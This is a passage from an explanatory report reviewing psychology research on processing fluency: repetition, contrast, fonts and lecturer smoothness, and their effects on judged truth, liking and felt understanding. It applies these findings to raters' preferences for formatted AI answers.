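The faster reading rules out the simplest explanation for the failure to replicate, that the colours were too similar to affect reading. It doesn't quite show that people noticed the difference, since people can read text faster without it feeling easier. The studies were also conceptual replications, so a difference in procedure may explain why their results differed from Hansen's. Even so, anyone who believes that easily visible print makes claims seem truer has to explain why it made reading faster without affecting belief.

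A very small effect could still exist. If each participant judges both easy and hard-to-read statements, an experiment needs about 460 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = .13, where d is the average difference in judgments divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. Many fluency experiments have been far smaller, so a single result from one of them, significant or not, is weak evidence about an effect of this size.

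### Is repetition a stronger kind of ease?

Repetition has a larger and better-established effect than contrast. Two reviewers of Ye and colleagues' article accepted that contrast has usually had a smaller effect, but objected to the inference that ease of understanding therefore matters more than ease of seeing. They argued in the *Peer Review File* that researchers can't compare the two kinds of fluency unless both manipulations make statements feel equally easy.

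We can put the objection as a simple product:

Effect on judged truth = increase in felt ease × effect of each unit of ease

Suppose repetition raises felt ease by one unit and judged truth by .37. If changing the contrast raises felt ease by only .35 units, it will raise judged truth by about .13 (.35 × .37), even if every kind of ease is equally convincing. Ye and colleagues accepted this point and revised their introduction to say that the difference might reflect how strongly each manipulation affects felt ease.

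In Silva and colleagues' second experiment, people responded about 700 milliseconds faster to repeated statements than to new ones, but only about 280 milliseconds faster to high-contrast statements than to low-contrast ones. This suggests that repetition eased processing more than contrast did. Response time is an imperfect measure of felt ease, but a gap that large makes it risky to compare the two manipulations' effects on judged truth directly.

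The objection doesn't explain all the evidence. If contrast and repetition produced the same feeling in different amounts, then teaching people to distrust that feeling should change how they respond to both. Silva and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by using feedback to teach one group of students that high-contrast statements were false and another that repeated statements were false. The 20 students in the contrast group then called 46 percent of high-contrast statements true, compared with 51 percent of low-contrast ones, so the lesson carried over. The lesson didn't carry over for the 25 students in the repetition group, who called 62 percent of repeated statements true, compared with 54 percent of new ones.

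The second experiment is the one in which students applied the lesson to contrast but not to repetition. These are the changes in how often the 47 students answered "true", calculated from the published averages:

| Training | Effect of repetition | Effect of high contrast |
|---|---|---|
| High contrast meant true | +7.8 points | +5.8 points |
| High contrast meant false | +16.5 points | −6.5 points |

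A difference in strength alone can't easily explain the opposite effects in the second row. People may be able to tell the two kinds of ease apart, or they may have learned only a rule about pale print. If they learned only the rule, the experiment doesn't show whether the two kinds of ease feel different.

Another reviewer of Ye and colleagues' article pointed out that no direct evidence supports the explanation based on strength, and that some evidence suggests conceptual and perceptual fluency differ in kind. For example, Vogel and colleagues found that repetition had more effect on judged truth, and contrast had more effect on judged beauty. The question remains open, but in either case, making print easier to see does little to make claims more believable, at least by the amounts researchers have tried.

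### Rhymes and photographs

Rhyme changes the wording of a claim while keeping roughly the same meaning, so it resembles the smooth prose of an AI answer more than contrast does. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* summarises an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme. In 2013, Filkuková and Klempe found that people also rated rhyming advertising slogans as more trustworthy.

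These results suggest that wording can affect how true a statement seems, but not necessarily by making it easier to process. People may believe a rhyme because they like it, admire its skill or take it for an old, trusted proverb. A saying is also much shorter than an explanation of how batteries work, and hardly anyone expects evidence for it.

The effect of photographs on belief has better replication evidence. When a claim appears with a related photograph that doesn't show whether it is true, people tend to believe it more, which researchers call truthiness. In six preregistered experiments, people judged claims with photographs true more often than claims without them. Showing the photographs in an earlier phase, before people judged the claims, made no reliable difference to the size of the effect. The experimenters had expected a larger effect because people might then be less aware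 of the photographs' influence.

The effect also varied between claims. Ease is a possible explanation, since a picture of a battery could help readers imagine what a claim about batteries describes. But a picture also gives readers material to think with, so some may treat it as weak evidence. So although the effect of photographs is fairly secure, we can infer little from it about headings or bold type, which add no information.

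### What readers already know

In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement produces a truth effect even when people know whether the statement is true. Researchers had long assumed that people rely on ease only when they don't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people may go by the ease of a statement without checking it against what they know.

The disagreement is about which comes first. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If knowledge comes first, the probability of calling a false statement true is

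(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If ease comes first, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose repetition raises F from .1 to .3 and G is .5. For a falsehood that people recognise 90 percent of the time (K = .9), the chance that they judge it true rises from 5.5 to 6.5 percent under the first formula and from 14.5 to 33.5 percent under the second. Repetition is therefore a much greater risk to knowledgeable readers if the second formula is right.

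Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identifies two problems with that comparison. In the original knowledge-first model, the data couldn't separate ease from guessing, because different combinations of the two give the same predictions. For example, F = .2 with G = .5 and F = .5 with G = .2 both make the part in square brackets .6. The model also assumed that people recognise falsehoods as readily as truths, although a true statement matches what is in memory and a false one only contradicts it.

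With both problems fixed, the two models fitted the existing data about equally well. Two further experiments, with 324 people in total, favoured the knowledge-first model. The first included statements so implausible that almost anyone should know they were false, because the models differ most on such statements. It is still unclear why the results differ from Fazio's, but the newer work gives some reason to think that firm knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition.

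This helps only raters who have the knowledge. If K is 0, both formulas give the same rise, from 55 to 65 percent. K is probably close to 0 for a rater with no background in chemistry on the battery question, so the debate over which comes first hardly matters there.

### Paying attention to accuracy

Bell and colleagues' second experiment was almost identical to their first, except that its 519 participants judged the truth of each statement when they first read it. They later rated repeated and new statements as about equally true. Ye and colleagues' revised draft reports the same pattern across many studies. Repetition had an effect of .10 (−.03 to .23) when people judged truth at first exposure, compared with .47 when they just read or listened.

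Bell and colleagues' best explanation is that people sometimes remember their earlier verdict and use it instead of relying on ease. Consistent with this, people rated advertising claims lower at first reading and slightly lower again in the final test. The protection may be short-lived, because in earlier experiments the truth effect returned when the final test came days later.

Raters also judge accuracy when they first read an answer, but this is less reassuring than it may seem, because these experiments measured people's responses when they saw a statement for the second time. Raters see the formatting while making their first judgment, as the students in Reber and Schwarz's experiment did.

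Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, tested whether careful thought at the moment of judgment reduces the effect. They asked 113 students to judge statements after hearing a series of them. Some students were asked for their first intuitive judgments and others for careful, accurate ones. Half of each group also had to keep a string of letters in mind.

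Across all four groups, students rated repeated statements 1.45 points truer than new ones on a 7-point scale. The gap was 1.03 points among students who judged carefully and had nothing to remember, and about 1.6 points in the other three groups. Careful thought reduced the effect only when people had the mental capacity for it, and even then most of the effect remained.

The second experiment varied print contrast instead of repetition. The effect reversed among people judging carefully with nothing to remember, who found the easily visible statements less true. Perhaps they noticed the contrast and overcorrected for it. If formatting works the same way, a careful rater with enough time might become slightly suspicious of a polished answer, while a hurried one might still trust it more. This is one small experiment on an uncertain effect, so it would be unwise to count on either outcome.

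General warnings that some statements are false seem to have limited effect. In Ye and colleagues' revised draft, they had no detectable effect overall, although Jalbert and colleagues found in 2020 that they help when people receive them before the first reading. Information about particular statements can have a stronger effect. When people learned after the first reading that certain statements were false, repetition made those statements seem less true (g = −.90, from seven results). Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, though this finding rests on only five results. A company could give its raters such information only if it already knew which claims were false, and it would then need raters much less.

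### Which forms of ease have a secure effect

Of the forms of ease considered here, only repetition has a well-established effect on judged truth. The effect remains after correction for small-study effects, appears in large samples and occurs with false statements. Related photographs also make claims more believable, but perhaps not by making the claims easier to process. The evidence on rhyme is suggestive, and the evidence on print contrast is now too weak to support a general claim that text seems more true when it is easier to see. None of these experiments compared a smoothly worded explanation with a clumsy one, so the effect of good prose remains largely untested.

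The formatted battery answer could still benefit from repetition, because polished answers often say the same thing more than once. It might state in a bold heading that cold drains the battery, repeat this in a numbered point and close with a tip to recharge. Such repetition is a form of polish because it adds no new claim, and the evidence that ease makes claims seem truer is strongest for repetition. But repetition has had the least effect when people check a claim from the start, as a rater may.

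## Whether easy text is liked more

A rater who chooses the formatted battery answer may have enjoyed reading it, thought well of whoever wrote it, or believed what it said. These judgments often go together, but people also enjoy novels without believing them, and follow correct instructions while thinking the author writes badly. Making print easier to see has at most a small effect on belief, but it can have a much larger effect on liking.

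### Why ease might feel good

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed that easy processing is mildly pleasant and that people attribute the pleasure to whatever they are looking at. Ease might feel good because it usually means recognition is going well, or that something is familiar and therefore unlikely to be harmful. The effect should be strongest when the ease is unexpected and people don't know its source.

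There is some physiological evidence that people find easy processing pleasant. Reber and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded the activity of people's facial muscles. Things that were easy to process increased activity in the muscle used for smiling, but not in the one used for frowning. This happened within three seconds, before people gave any rating.

Winkielman and Fazendeiro then tested whether people rely on the pleasure or on the ease itself. People liked pictures more after reading a related word, such as "key" before a picture of a lock. This preference remained when participants were told that background music might affect how easily things came to mind, but disappeared when they were told that the music might affect their feelings. They apparently discounted their pleasure once the music could explain it. So ease may affect liking through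 pleasure and judged truth mainly through a sense of familiarity, in which case either judgment could change without the other.

People can even attribute a feeling of ease to something that didn't cause it. Knight, Flavell and Mattys (2025), in *Sounds easy, looks nice*, had people listen for a change in pitch in a tone partly hidden by noise while an unrelated shape moved across the screen. In three experiments, with 40, 50 and 50 people, participants rated the shapes about 8, 7 and 5 points higher on a 200-point scale when the listening task was easier. These effects are small, and they were less reliable for shapes that stood still, as text does.

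Ease doesn't always increase liking. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, note that some studies have found the opposite, and treat pleasure and interest as separate responses. A very easy answer could therefore be pleasant to read but dull.

### Clear and unclear pictures

The early experiments in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (1998), with 109 participants in total, found that people judged shapes prettier when they contrasted more with the background. In a later study, contrast affected how attractive people found circles shown for up to three seconds, but not circles shown for ten. This supports the idea that ease of seeing matters rather than contrast itself, since ten seconds is enough to see a circle easily even at low contrast.

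*Everything's Relative?* (Forster, Gerger and Leder, 2015) tested whether people need a comparison before they like easy-to-see pictures more. Participants briefly saw line drawings of everyday objects, either clean or covered in visual noise. In the first experiment, 32 people saw only clean drawings and 32 saw only noisy ones. People found the clean drawings easier to see but didn't like them more. The average liking ratings, calculated from the published figures, were 3.77 out of 7 for clean drawings and 3.92 for noisy ones. In the second experiment, 33 people saw both kinds and rated the clean ones 4.26 and the noisy ones 3.23 on average.

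This could just reflect how people use rating scales, since someone who sees only noisy drawings may give a typical one a middling score. But the two groups in the first experiment did differ in how easy they said the drawings were to see, so this explanation would have to apply to ratings of liking but not of ease. The result also fits Wänke and Hansen's argument in *Relative Processing Fluency* (2015) that changes in ease may affect judgments more than its current level does. Raters usually compare two answers, the situation in which Forster and colleagues found an effect on liking.

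The people who saw both kinds of drawing were also slightly more certain of their liking ratings for the clean ones (6.33 out of 7, against 6.03). However, liking is a matter of taste, so these ratings had no correct answer.

### Long words and clever authors

People also seem to like words that are easy to say. The review *Fluency, prediction and motivation* reports that they prefer names that are easier to pronounce, including brand names. Judgments of a whole text may extend to its author. In a survey of 110 Stanford students, 86.4 percent admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) tested whether this works.

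In the first experiment, students read part of a personal statement from an application to study English literature. Some read the original, while others read a version with either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one replaced, where possible, by its longest synonym in a thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). In the other experiments, students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

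| Experiment | Students | Easier version | Harder version | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original essay or longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
| 2. Simpler or more complex translation of Descartes | 39 | 6.5 (named), 4.7 (anonymous) | 5.6 (named), 4.0 (anonymous) | .06 |
| 3. Simplified or original sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
| 4. Ordinary or hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |
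| 5. Normal print or a printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | .01 |

The first four experiments suggest that harder text makes its author look less able. In the fifth, where the text was streaked because the printer was low on toner, the harder text made its author look more able. Oppenheimer explained this as overcorrection, in which readers recognised the toner problem, knew that it wasn't the author's fault and made too much allowance for it.

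The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The p-values in the table were recalculated from the published test statistics, and those for the first four experiments are all close to the usual threshold of .05 or above it. Oppenheimer reported the first two as below .05 and used a one-sided test for the fourth. In the first experiment, the simple correlation between complexity and admission scores is significant at the .05 level (r = −.24). Four small studies with results in the same direction are still some evidence, but much weaker evidence if other attempts went unpublished. A limited search found no direct replication, though one may exist.

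Wording also had a smaller effect than reputation. Students who learned that Descartes had written the passage rated its author 1.6 to 1.8 points higher than students who thought it was anonymous, while the simpler translation raised ratings by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

None of these experiments measured whether readers believed the text. Elsewhere, three online experiments compared simple and complex versions of trivia statements. People read the complex versions more slowly, but the first two experiments found no effect on how true people judged the statements to be, and the third, which was preregistered, found only a small one. Needless complexity may therefore harm an author's reputation more than a claim's credibility, although the two sets of experiments used very different texts. Reputation could still affect credibility, because a rater who decides that a well-written answer comes from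 a capable model may trust the answer for that reason.

### Truth and beauty in the same experiment

Vogel and colleagues proposed the fluency-specificity hypothesis, which holds that people rely most on the kind of ease that seems relevant to what they are judging. Ease of understanding should matter more for judgments of truth, and ease of seeing should matter more for judgments of beauty. They tested this by varying both kinds of ease independently and measuring both judgments.

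In Experiment 1, 264 people first read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each was. They then saw 56 statements, half of them new and half paraphrases of the ones they had read. Each statement had either low contrast with its background (a ratio below 1.5, where 1 would make the text invisible) or high contrast (a ratio above 4.5). Half of the participants rated every statement from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), and the other half from 1 (ugly) to 6 (pretty).

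People who rated only beauty might have stopped reading and just looked at the colours. Experiment 2 prevented this because its 102 participants saw each statement for five seconds and learned only after it disappeared whether to judge its truth or beauty.

The results below are differences in average ratings, with partial eta squared (ηp²) in brackets. This measure of effect size compares the variation that a factor produces with the variation left unexplained:

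ηp² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

| Judgment | Effect of repeating the meaning | Effect of high contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, truth | +0.43 (.23) | +0.10 (.06) |
| Experiment 1, beauty | no significant effect | +1.00 (.40) |
| Experiment 2, truth | +0.82 (.52) | +0.24 (.14) |
| Experiment 2, beauty | +0.16 (.05) | +1.28 (.67) |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because repetition affected judgments of truth more than judgments of beauty, and contrast did the reverse. It helps answer an objection from Ye and colleagues' reviewers, that repetition may make statements feel easier than contrast does. If that were the whole explanation, the ratio of contrast's effect to repetition's effect should be the same for truth and beauty, however much weight ease has in each judgment. In Experiment 2 the ratio was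 about 0.3 for truth (0.24 / 0.82) and 8 for beauty (1.28 / 0.16), which a difference in strength alone can't explain.

This doesn't prove that there are two kinds of felt ease. People may find faint lettering ugly even when they can read it easily, and these experiments didn't rule that out, unlike the one with the ten-second circles. Repetition could likewise affect judged truth through memory rather than ease. The practical result for a rater would be much the same, because the look of the text still affected liking far more than belief.

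Contrast slightly raised judged truth in both experiments. Aktepe and Heck later found no such effect, so even this small effect is uncertain.

In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) defends the opposing view that different sources of ease feel alike and that people are insensitive to where the feeling comes from. For example, people expect an exercise routine to be harder when its instructions are in a hard-to-read font. Vogel and colleagues accept that such mismatches happen, but point out that earlier studies usually varied only one kind of ease at a time. People may use a less relevant feeling when they have no better one. If so, layout should influence belief most when a rater can get little from the content, as when both battery answers are easy to follow and the rater knows no chemistry.

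### What a preference between answers can't show

These results suggest that layout could make readers like an answer more without making them believe it much more. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments judged headings or bullet points. Unlike low-contrast text, a plain paragraph is already easy to read, so adding bold type probably improves its appearance by less than 1.28 points out of 6. Headings can also help readers follow the meaning, which may affect belief more than visibility does.

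But even if the inference is right, a rater's choice between two answers can't confirm it. Suppose again that raters choose the formatted version of an answer 60 percent of the time, which is worth 0.41 points of reward. In a simple model,

0.41 = (weight of liking × difference in liking) + (weight of belief × difference in belief)

The 0.41 could come entirely from liking, entirely from belief, or from any mixture of the two. The votes and the reward model trained on them would look the same in every case. But if the cause is liking, raters prefer a nicer-looking page and know it, whereas if it is belief, the formatting has changed what they think about batteries.

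A researcher could distinguish these cases by asking which answer is more pleasant to read and which is more likely to be correct. Ideally, different raters would answer the two questions, as in Experiment 1, because someone who has just said they like an answer may feel some pressure to call it correct. A third question, about how capable the writer seems, would show whether good presentation was improving the model's reputation.

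### When the clearer answer is better

Preferring easy text is not always a bias. Suppose two answers about a phone battery make the same correct claims, but one puts the advice to warm the phone first, while the other buries it in the middle of a long, tangled sentence. A user who reads the clearer answer is more likely to warm the phone instead of looking for a charger. A rater who prefers that answer has noticed a real difference in quality.

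Some of Oppenheimer's results may have the same explanation. He worried that essays full of mechanically chosen synonyms were simply worse, and that one of the Descartes translations was less skilful. The third experiment partly addresses this worry. Mechanically replacing long words with shorter ones improved ratings of the author, so the replacement process itself can't have lowered ratings in the first experiment. But the shorter words may have made the abstract better as well as easier, in which case readers were right to be more impressed.

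Ease can also be a clue to the quality of an argument. Schwarz notes that coherent material is easier to process than material that contradicts itself. A rater may struggle with an explanation because it doesn't make sense.

We can test whether a preference for clear answers is deserved by checking what readers can do afterwards. If people who read the clear answer are better at saying what to do with a cold phone, its clarity is worth rewarding. If they do no better and only enjoyed it more, the preference reflects appearance. That enjoyment may still be worth something to users, but it isn't evidence that the answer is more accurate.

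Clarity is much less useful when the answer is wrong, because it helps readers understand something false. A rater who correctly judges the formatted answer to be clearer can still be wrong to choose it. NVIDIA's rule that correctness comes first prevents this mistake only when the rater can tell which answer is correct.

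## Whether ease inflates felt understanding and reduces checking

A reader can find an explanation clear without having understood it. If easy reading makes people think they understand more than they do, a rater might finish the formatted battery answer feeling well informed and see no need to look anything up. Some psychologists have also claimed that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, in which case making answers harder to read would be a simple way to get better verdicts. Either claim could be true without the other. There is fairly good evidence that ease can make people overrate their learning, at least in some settings, but the evidence that hard-to-read print improves thinking has mostly not held up.

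### Confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated rater who feels 70 percent sure of each of 50 verdicts will be right about 35 times. Over a whole set of verdicts, a simple measure of poor calibration is

Overconfidence = average confidence − percentage correct

In a hypothetical example, a rater gives 100 verdicts and gets 60 right. Polishing the text raises the rater's confidence in every verdict by 15 points but doesn't change any of the verdicts.

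| | Number correct | Confidence with plain answers | Confidence with polished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 surer verdicts | 35 | 70% | 85% |
| 50 less sure verdicts | 25 | 50% | 65% |
| All 100 verdicts | 60 | 60% | 75% |

The rater is perfectly calibrated with plain answers and overconfident by 15 points with polished ones. Polish has not harmed their ability to tell strong verdicts from weak ones, because they are still surer of the verdicts that are more often right. But suppose the rater searches the web whenever their confidence is below 60 percent. They would check the 50 less sure verdicts, 25 of which are wrong, if the answers were plain, but would check none if the answers were polished.

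### Large print and predicted memory

Many studies of ease and calibration ask people to predict what they will remember, because researchers can then check the predictions against a memory test. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, showed 20 students a list of nouns one at a time, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point. After each word, the students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recalling it later. Their ratings averaged 60.8 for large words and 48.6 for small ones, but they recalled about the same number of each.

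In a second experiment, practice made students less overconfident, but they still gave higher ratings to words in large type. The 28 students studied and recalled one list, then did the same with another. Their average rating fell from 47 to 32, while recall rose slightly, from 20 to 23 percent. If we treat the ratings as predicted percentages, overconfidence fell from about 27 points to 9. People can apparently learn that they are too confident in general and still rely on a clue that doesn't help them predict what they will recall.

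Rhodes and Castel also warned 54 students in advance that font size doesn't affect how well people remember a word. The warning reduced the difference between ratings of large and small words to 3.6 points (d = 0.20, compared with 0.85 in the first experiment) but did not eliminate it. Only 17 students said afterwards that size had influenced their ratings, and the effect was nearly as large among those who denied it (3.3 points) as among those who reported it (4.3 points). Asking raters whether the layout swayed them may therefore reveal very little.

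Font size affected people's predictions of their memory less when they had a more reliable cue. Students studying pairs of words rated their chance of remembering related pairs, such as "lips" and "kiss", 49 points higher than unrelated pairs, such as "gate" and "bomb", and they did remember the related pairs better. Larger type raised their ratings by only 3.5 points.

Chang and Brainerd (2022), in *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, combined 93 experiments on predicted memory and 103 on actual memory. Larger print raised predicted memory by a Hedges' g of .38 (95 percent confidence interval .33 to .43) and actual memory by .05 (.02 to .08). So large print may improve memory very slightly, but people expect it to help much more.

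It is less clear that ease is responsible. In favour of ease, Rhodes and Castel found that print size made no difference to predictions when every word was made awkward to read by alternating capitals and small letters, as in "PiAnO". But Chang and Brainerd found the largest effect on predictions, about .65, when experiments compared medium print with very large print, which is harder to read. They also found almost no effect (.02, from six results) when experimenters told people that large words were harder to read or remember. Perhaps people believe that large words are memorable, and would predict the same without feeling any ease. A rater could likewise trust a formatted answer because they consider bullet points good teaching, regardless of how easy it was to read.

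The results are also a poor guide to passages of text. Chang and Brainerd found no reliable effect on predictions for sentences, or when each person saw only one print size, although each finding rests on fewer than ten results. Raters read whole sentences, as in the first case, but they usually see two answers that look different, unlike in the second.

### Smooth lecturers

Understanding an explanation takes more than remembering a noun, so experiments with lectures are more relevant. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one version, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the same instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to recall about half of the content, while those who saw the halting version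 expected to recall about a quarter. Both groups recalled about a quarter.

The second experiment in that paper measured study time, which is closer to checking. Students watched one of the videos and could then study a written script for as long as they liked. Study times did not differ significantly between the two groups, though students who saw the smooth lecture should have studied less if it had given them a false sense of understanding.

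Later studies mostly agree that smooth delivery does more for students' impressions than for their knowledge, although its effect on their confidence is less consistent:

- Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture. Smooth delivery improved ratings of the instructor, but neither test scores nor students' predictions of their scores rose consistently.
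- Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the pattern that their title describes.
- Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that the fluency of online lectures didn't affect what students learned but could bias how much they thought they had learned.
- Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, are the exception, since they found that smooth delivery can improve learning too.

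If students do sometimes learn more from a smooth lecturer, some of their extra confidence is deserved. The same is probably true of smooth prose, since simpler wording improved readers' comprehension in the Google experiment. Overconfidence grows only if felt understanding rises more than actual understanding, so researchers have to measure both.

A smooth lecturer is easier to follow than a halting one, but also seems more confident. In the 22-minute lecture, the fluent delivery was "strong, confident, and deliberate", while the halting delivery was uncertain and disengaged. Students may have taken the lecturer's confidence as a sign of good teaching. The equivalent in an AI answer would be an assured tone rather than headings or clear sentences.

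Even if ease makes readers feel informed, it may not make them check less. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, a sceptical commentary, argues that we have no good reason to think contrived differences in print also harm how people study in more natural settings. The study times in the 2013 experiment support this caution, but they don't settle whether raters check less, because raters are deciding whether to doubt a text, not how long to spend learning it.

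### Hard-to-read print and reasoning

The claim that hard-to-read print makes people think comes mainly from a 2007 study by Adam Alter and colleagues. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

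Alter and colleagues gave the test to 40 Princeton students, printing it in ordinary black type for half and in small, pale grey italics for the rest. Students who read the ordinary type solved 1.90 problems on average, and those who read the grey italics solved 2.45 (p = .03). The researchers explained this as another case of misattribution. They proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading the problems for difficulty in the problems themselves, and so thought harder.

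Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that study with 16 attempts to replicate it. The 3,657 people who had normal print solved 1.43 problems on average, and the 3,710 who had hard-to-read print solved 1.42. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read print ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Even the upper limit is less than a tenth of the difference in the original study. One online experiment supplied about 70 percent of the participants, but an analysis that counted each experiment equally also found no effect.

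Meyer and colleagues also identified the probable source of the original result. The students with normal print seem to have done badly on one problem by chance. All of the improvement came from that problem, which asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Sixteen of the 20 students with hard-to-read print solved it, but only 4 of the 20 with normal print did. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the students with normal print had also solved it, the original p-value would have been .36.

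Alter and colleagues responded to early failures by proposing that hard print helps only people able to benefit from further thought. This is reasonable, since more effort doesn't help someone who can't do the problem. But Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students (2.16 problems with normal print, 2.09 with hard print) or among people with high scores on a test of general intelligence. In two experiments, they let participants try again after telling them that the tempting answers were wrong. The 2,145 people who then solved every problem had the ability to do so, yet their first-attempt scores had been 2.46 with normal print and 2.45 with hard print. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit at any level of numerical skill.

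The failures probably did not happen because the hard print was too easy to read. In the largest experiment, participants rated its difficulty 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for the normal print. In the four experiments that timed people, they also took slightly longer with the hard print, 53 seconds against 50. According to Meyer and colleagues, a 2013 study by Valerie Thompson and others also did not find that hard print made people less confident in their answers. So there is no sign that hard print improves calibration on these problems, because it made people neither more accurate nor less confident.

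Alter and colleagues had reported a similar benefit for syllogisms, short arguments that people must judge valid or invalid. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the original effect as a d of 0.64 and the result from the large Many Labs 2 project as −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01).

Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) point out in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* that people taking such tests can get better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or just become less willing to call anything valid. The percentage of correct answers may not distinguish these two changes. The same problem applies to raters. If ugly print made them suspicious of every answer, they would accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

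### Noticing that a question is wrong

Most people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It resembles a rater's task more than the widget problem does, because people already have the knowledge they need and simply fail to notice the mistake.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. They had warned people that some questions might have no correct answer. In their first experiment, 15 of 17 people answered "two" when the font was easy to read, compared with 8 of 15 when it was hard to read. But people also gave fewer correct answers to an ordinary question when the font was hard to read. Song and Schwarz concluded that difficulty makes people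 less willing to go with the first answer that comes to mind, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes:

| Study | People | Said "two", easy font | Said "two", hard font | Warned about faulty questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, first experiment | 32 | 88% | 53% | Yes |
| Meyer and colleagues | 539 | 69% | 66% | No |
| Boskovic | 51 | 92% | 69% | Yes |

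Meyer and colleagues put the question to people waiting for fireworks in Boston. If their two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 points in the wrong direction to about 11 in the predicted one, far below the original 35. Boskovic (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, reports a statistically significant difference (p = .04) from a preregistered student project with online participants, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .08. The hard font made no significant difference to the ordinary question in this study, so the drawback that Song and Schwarz found may not be real either.

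The warning could explain the disagreement if a hard font helps only people who are already looking for mistakes, as raters are supposed to be. In that case, the fireworks study would be a poor guide to what raters would do, although it is by far the largest. But the two positive studies are so small that their results could plausibly be due to chance, and Boskovic suggests that the font was odd enough for participants to guess the purpose of the experiment. A large study that includes the warning would help settle this.

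### Why ugly answers are not a remedy

A rater who finds the tidy battery answer easy to follow may overestimate how well they understand batteries. The experiments on fonts and lectures make this plausible, but they measured what people thought they had learned, while a rater has to decide whether an answer is true. A rater's feeling of understanding is probably weak evidence that they understand the subject, and even weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because people can fully understand a false explanation.

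If polish inflates confidence, raters could be shown either plain, readable text or text made deliberately hard to read. Plain text could remove a source of overconfidence without requiring extra effort from raters, though they would lose any help the headings gave them. Deliberately hard-to-read text is worth using only if it improves thinking, and on reasoning problems it almost certainly doesn't. The Moses studies leave open the possibility that it slightly helps people who are looking for errors, but also that it leads them to reject more correct answers.

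Hard-to-read text doesn't seem to help people learn more, either. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* reports that several studies found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a typeface with slanted, broken letters designed to aid memory. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* describes a meta-analysis of 25 articles with 3,135 participants, which found that hard-to-read print had essentially no effect on recall (d = −0.01).

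Delay is a more promising remedy for false understanding. Chang and Brainerd note that people predict their memory much better after a delay than immediately after studying. Font size also had less effect on delayed predictions (.18, against .40), although only six results were available. A rater could do something similar by looking away from the battery answer and trying to explain why the phone switched off. If the rater failed, some of the understanding had come from having the page in view. A rater who succeeded would still need another source to check whether the explanation is true.

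## Whether raters prefer formatted model answers

Participants in the experiments on fonts, trivia and lectures didn't judge AI answers. The argument about raters therefore also depends on its third premise, that ease of reading influences raters when they compare such answers. In large collections of real votes, people tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers, but the reason is much less clear. Language models now make many of these comparisons too, and some favour formatting far more strongly than people seem to, so claims about human and model raters need separate evidence.

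### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that opened in 2023 for comparing AI models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one or calls a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking.

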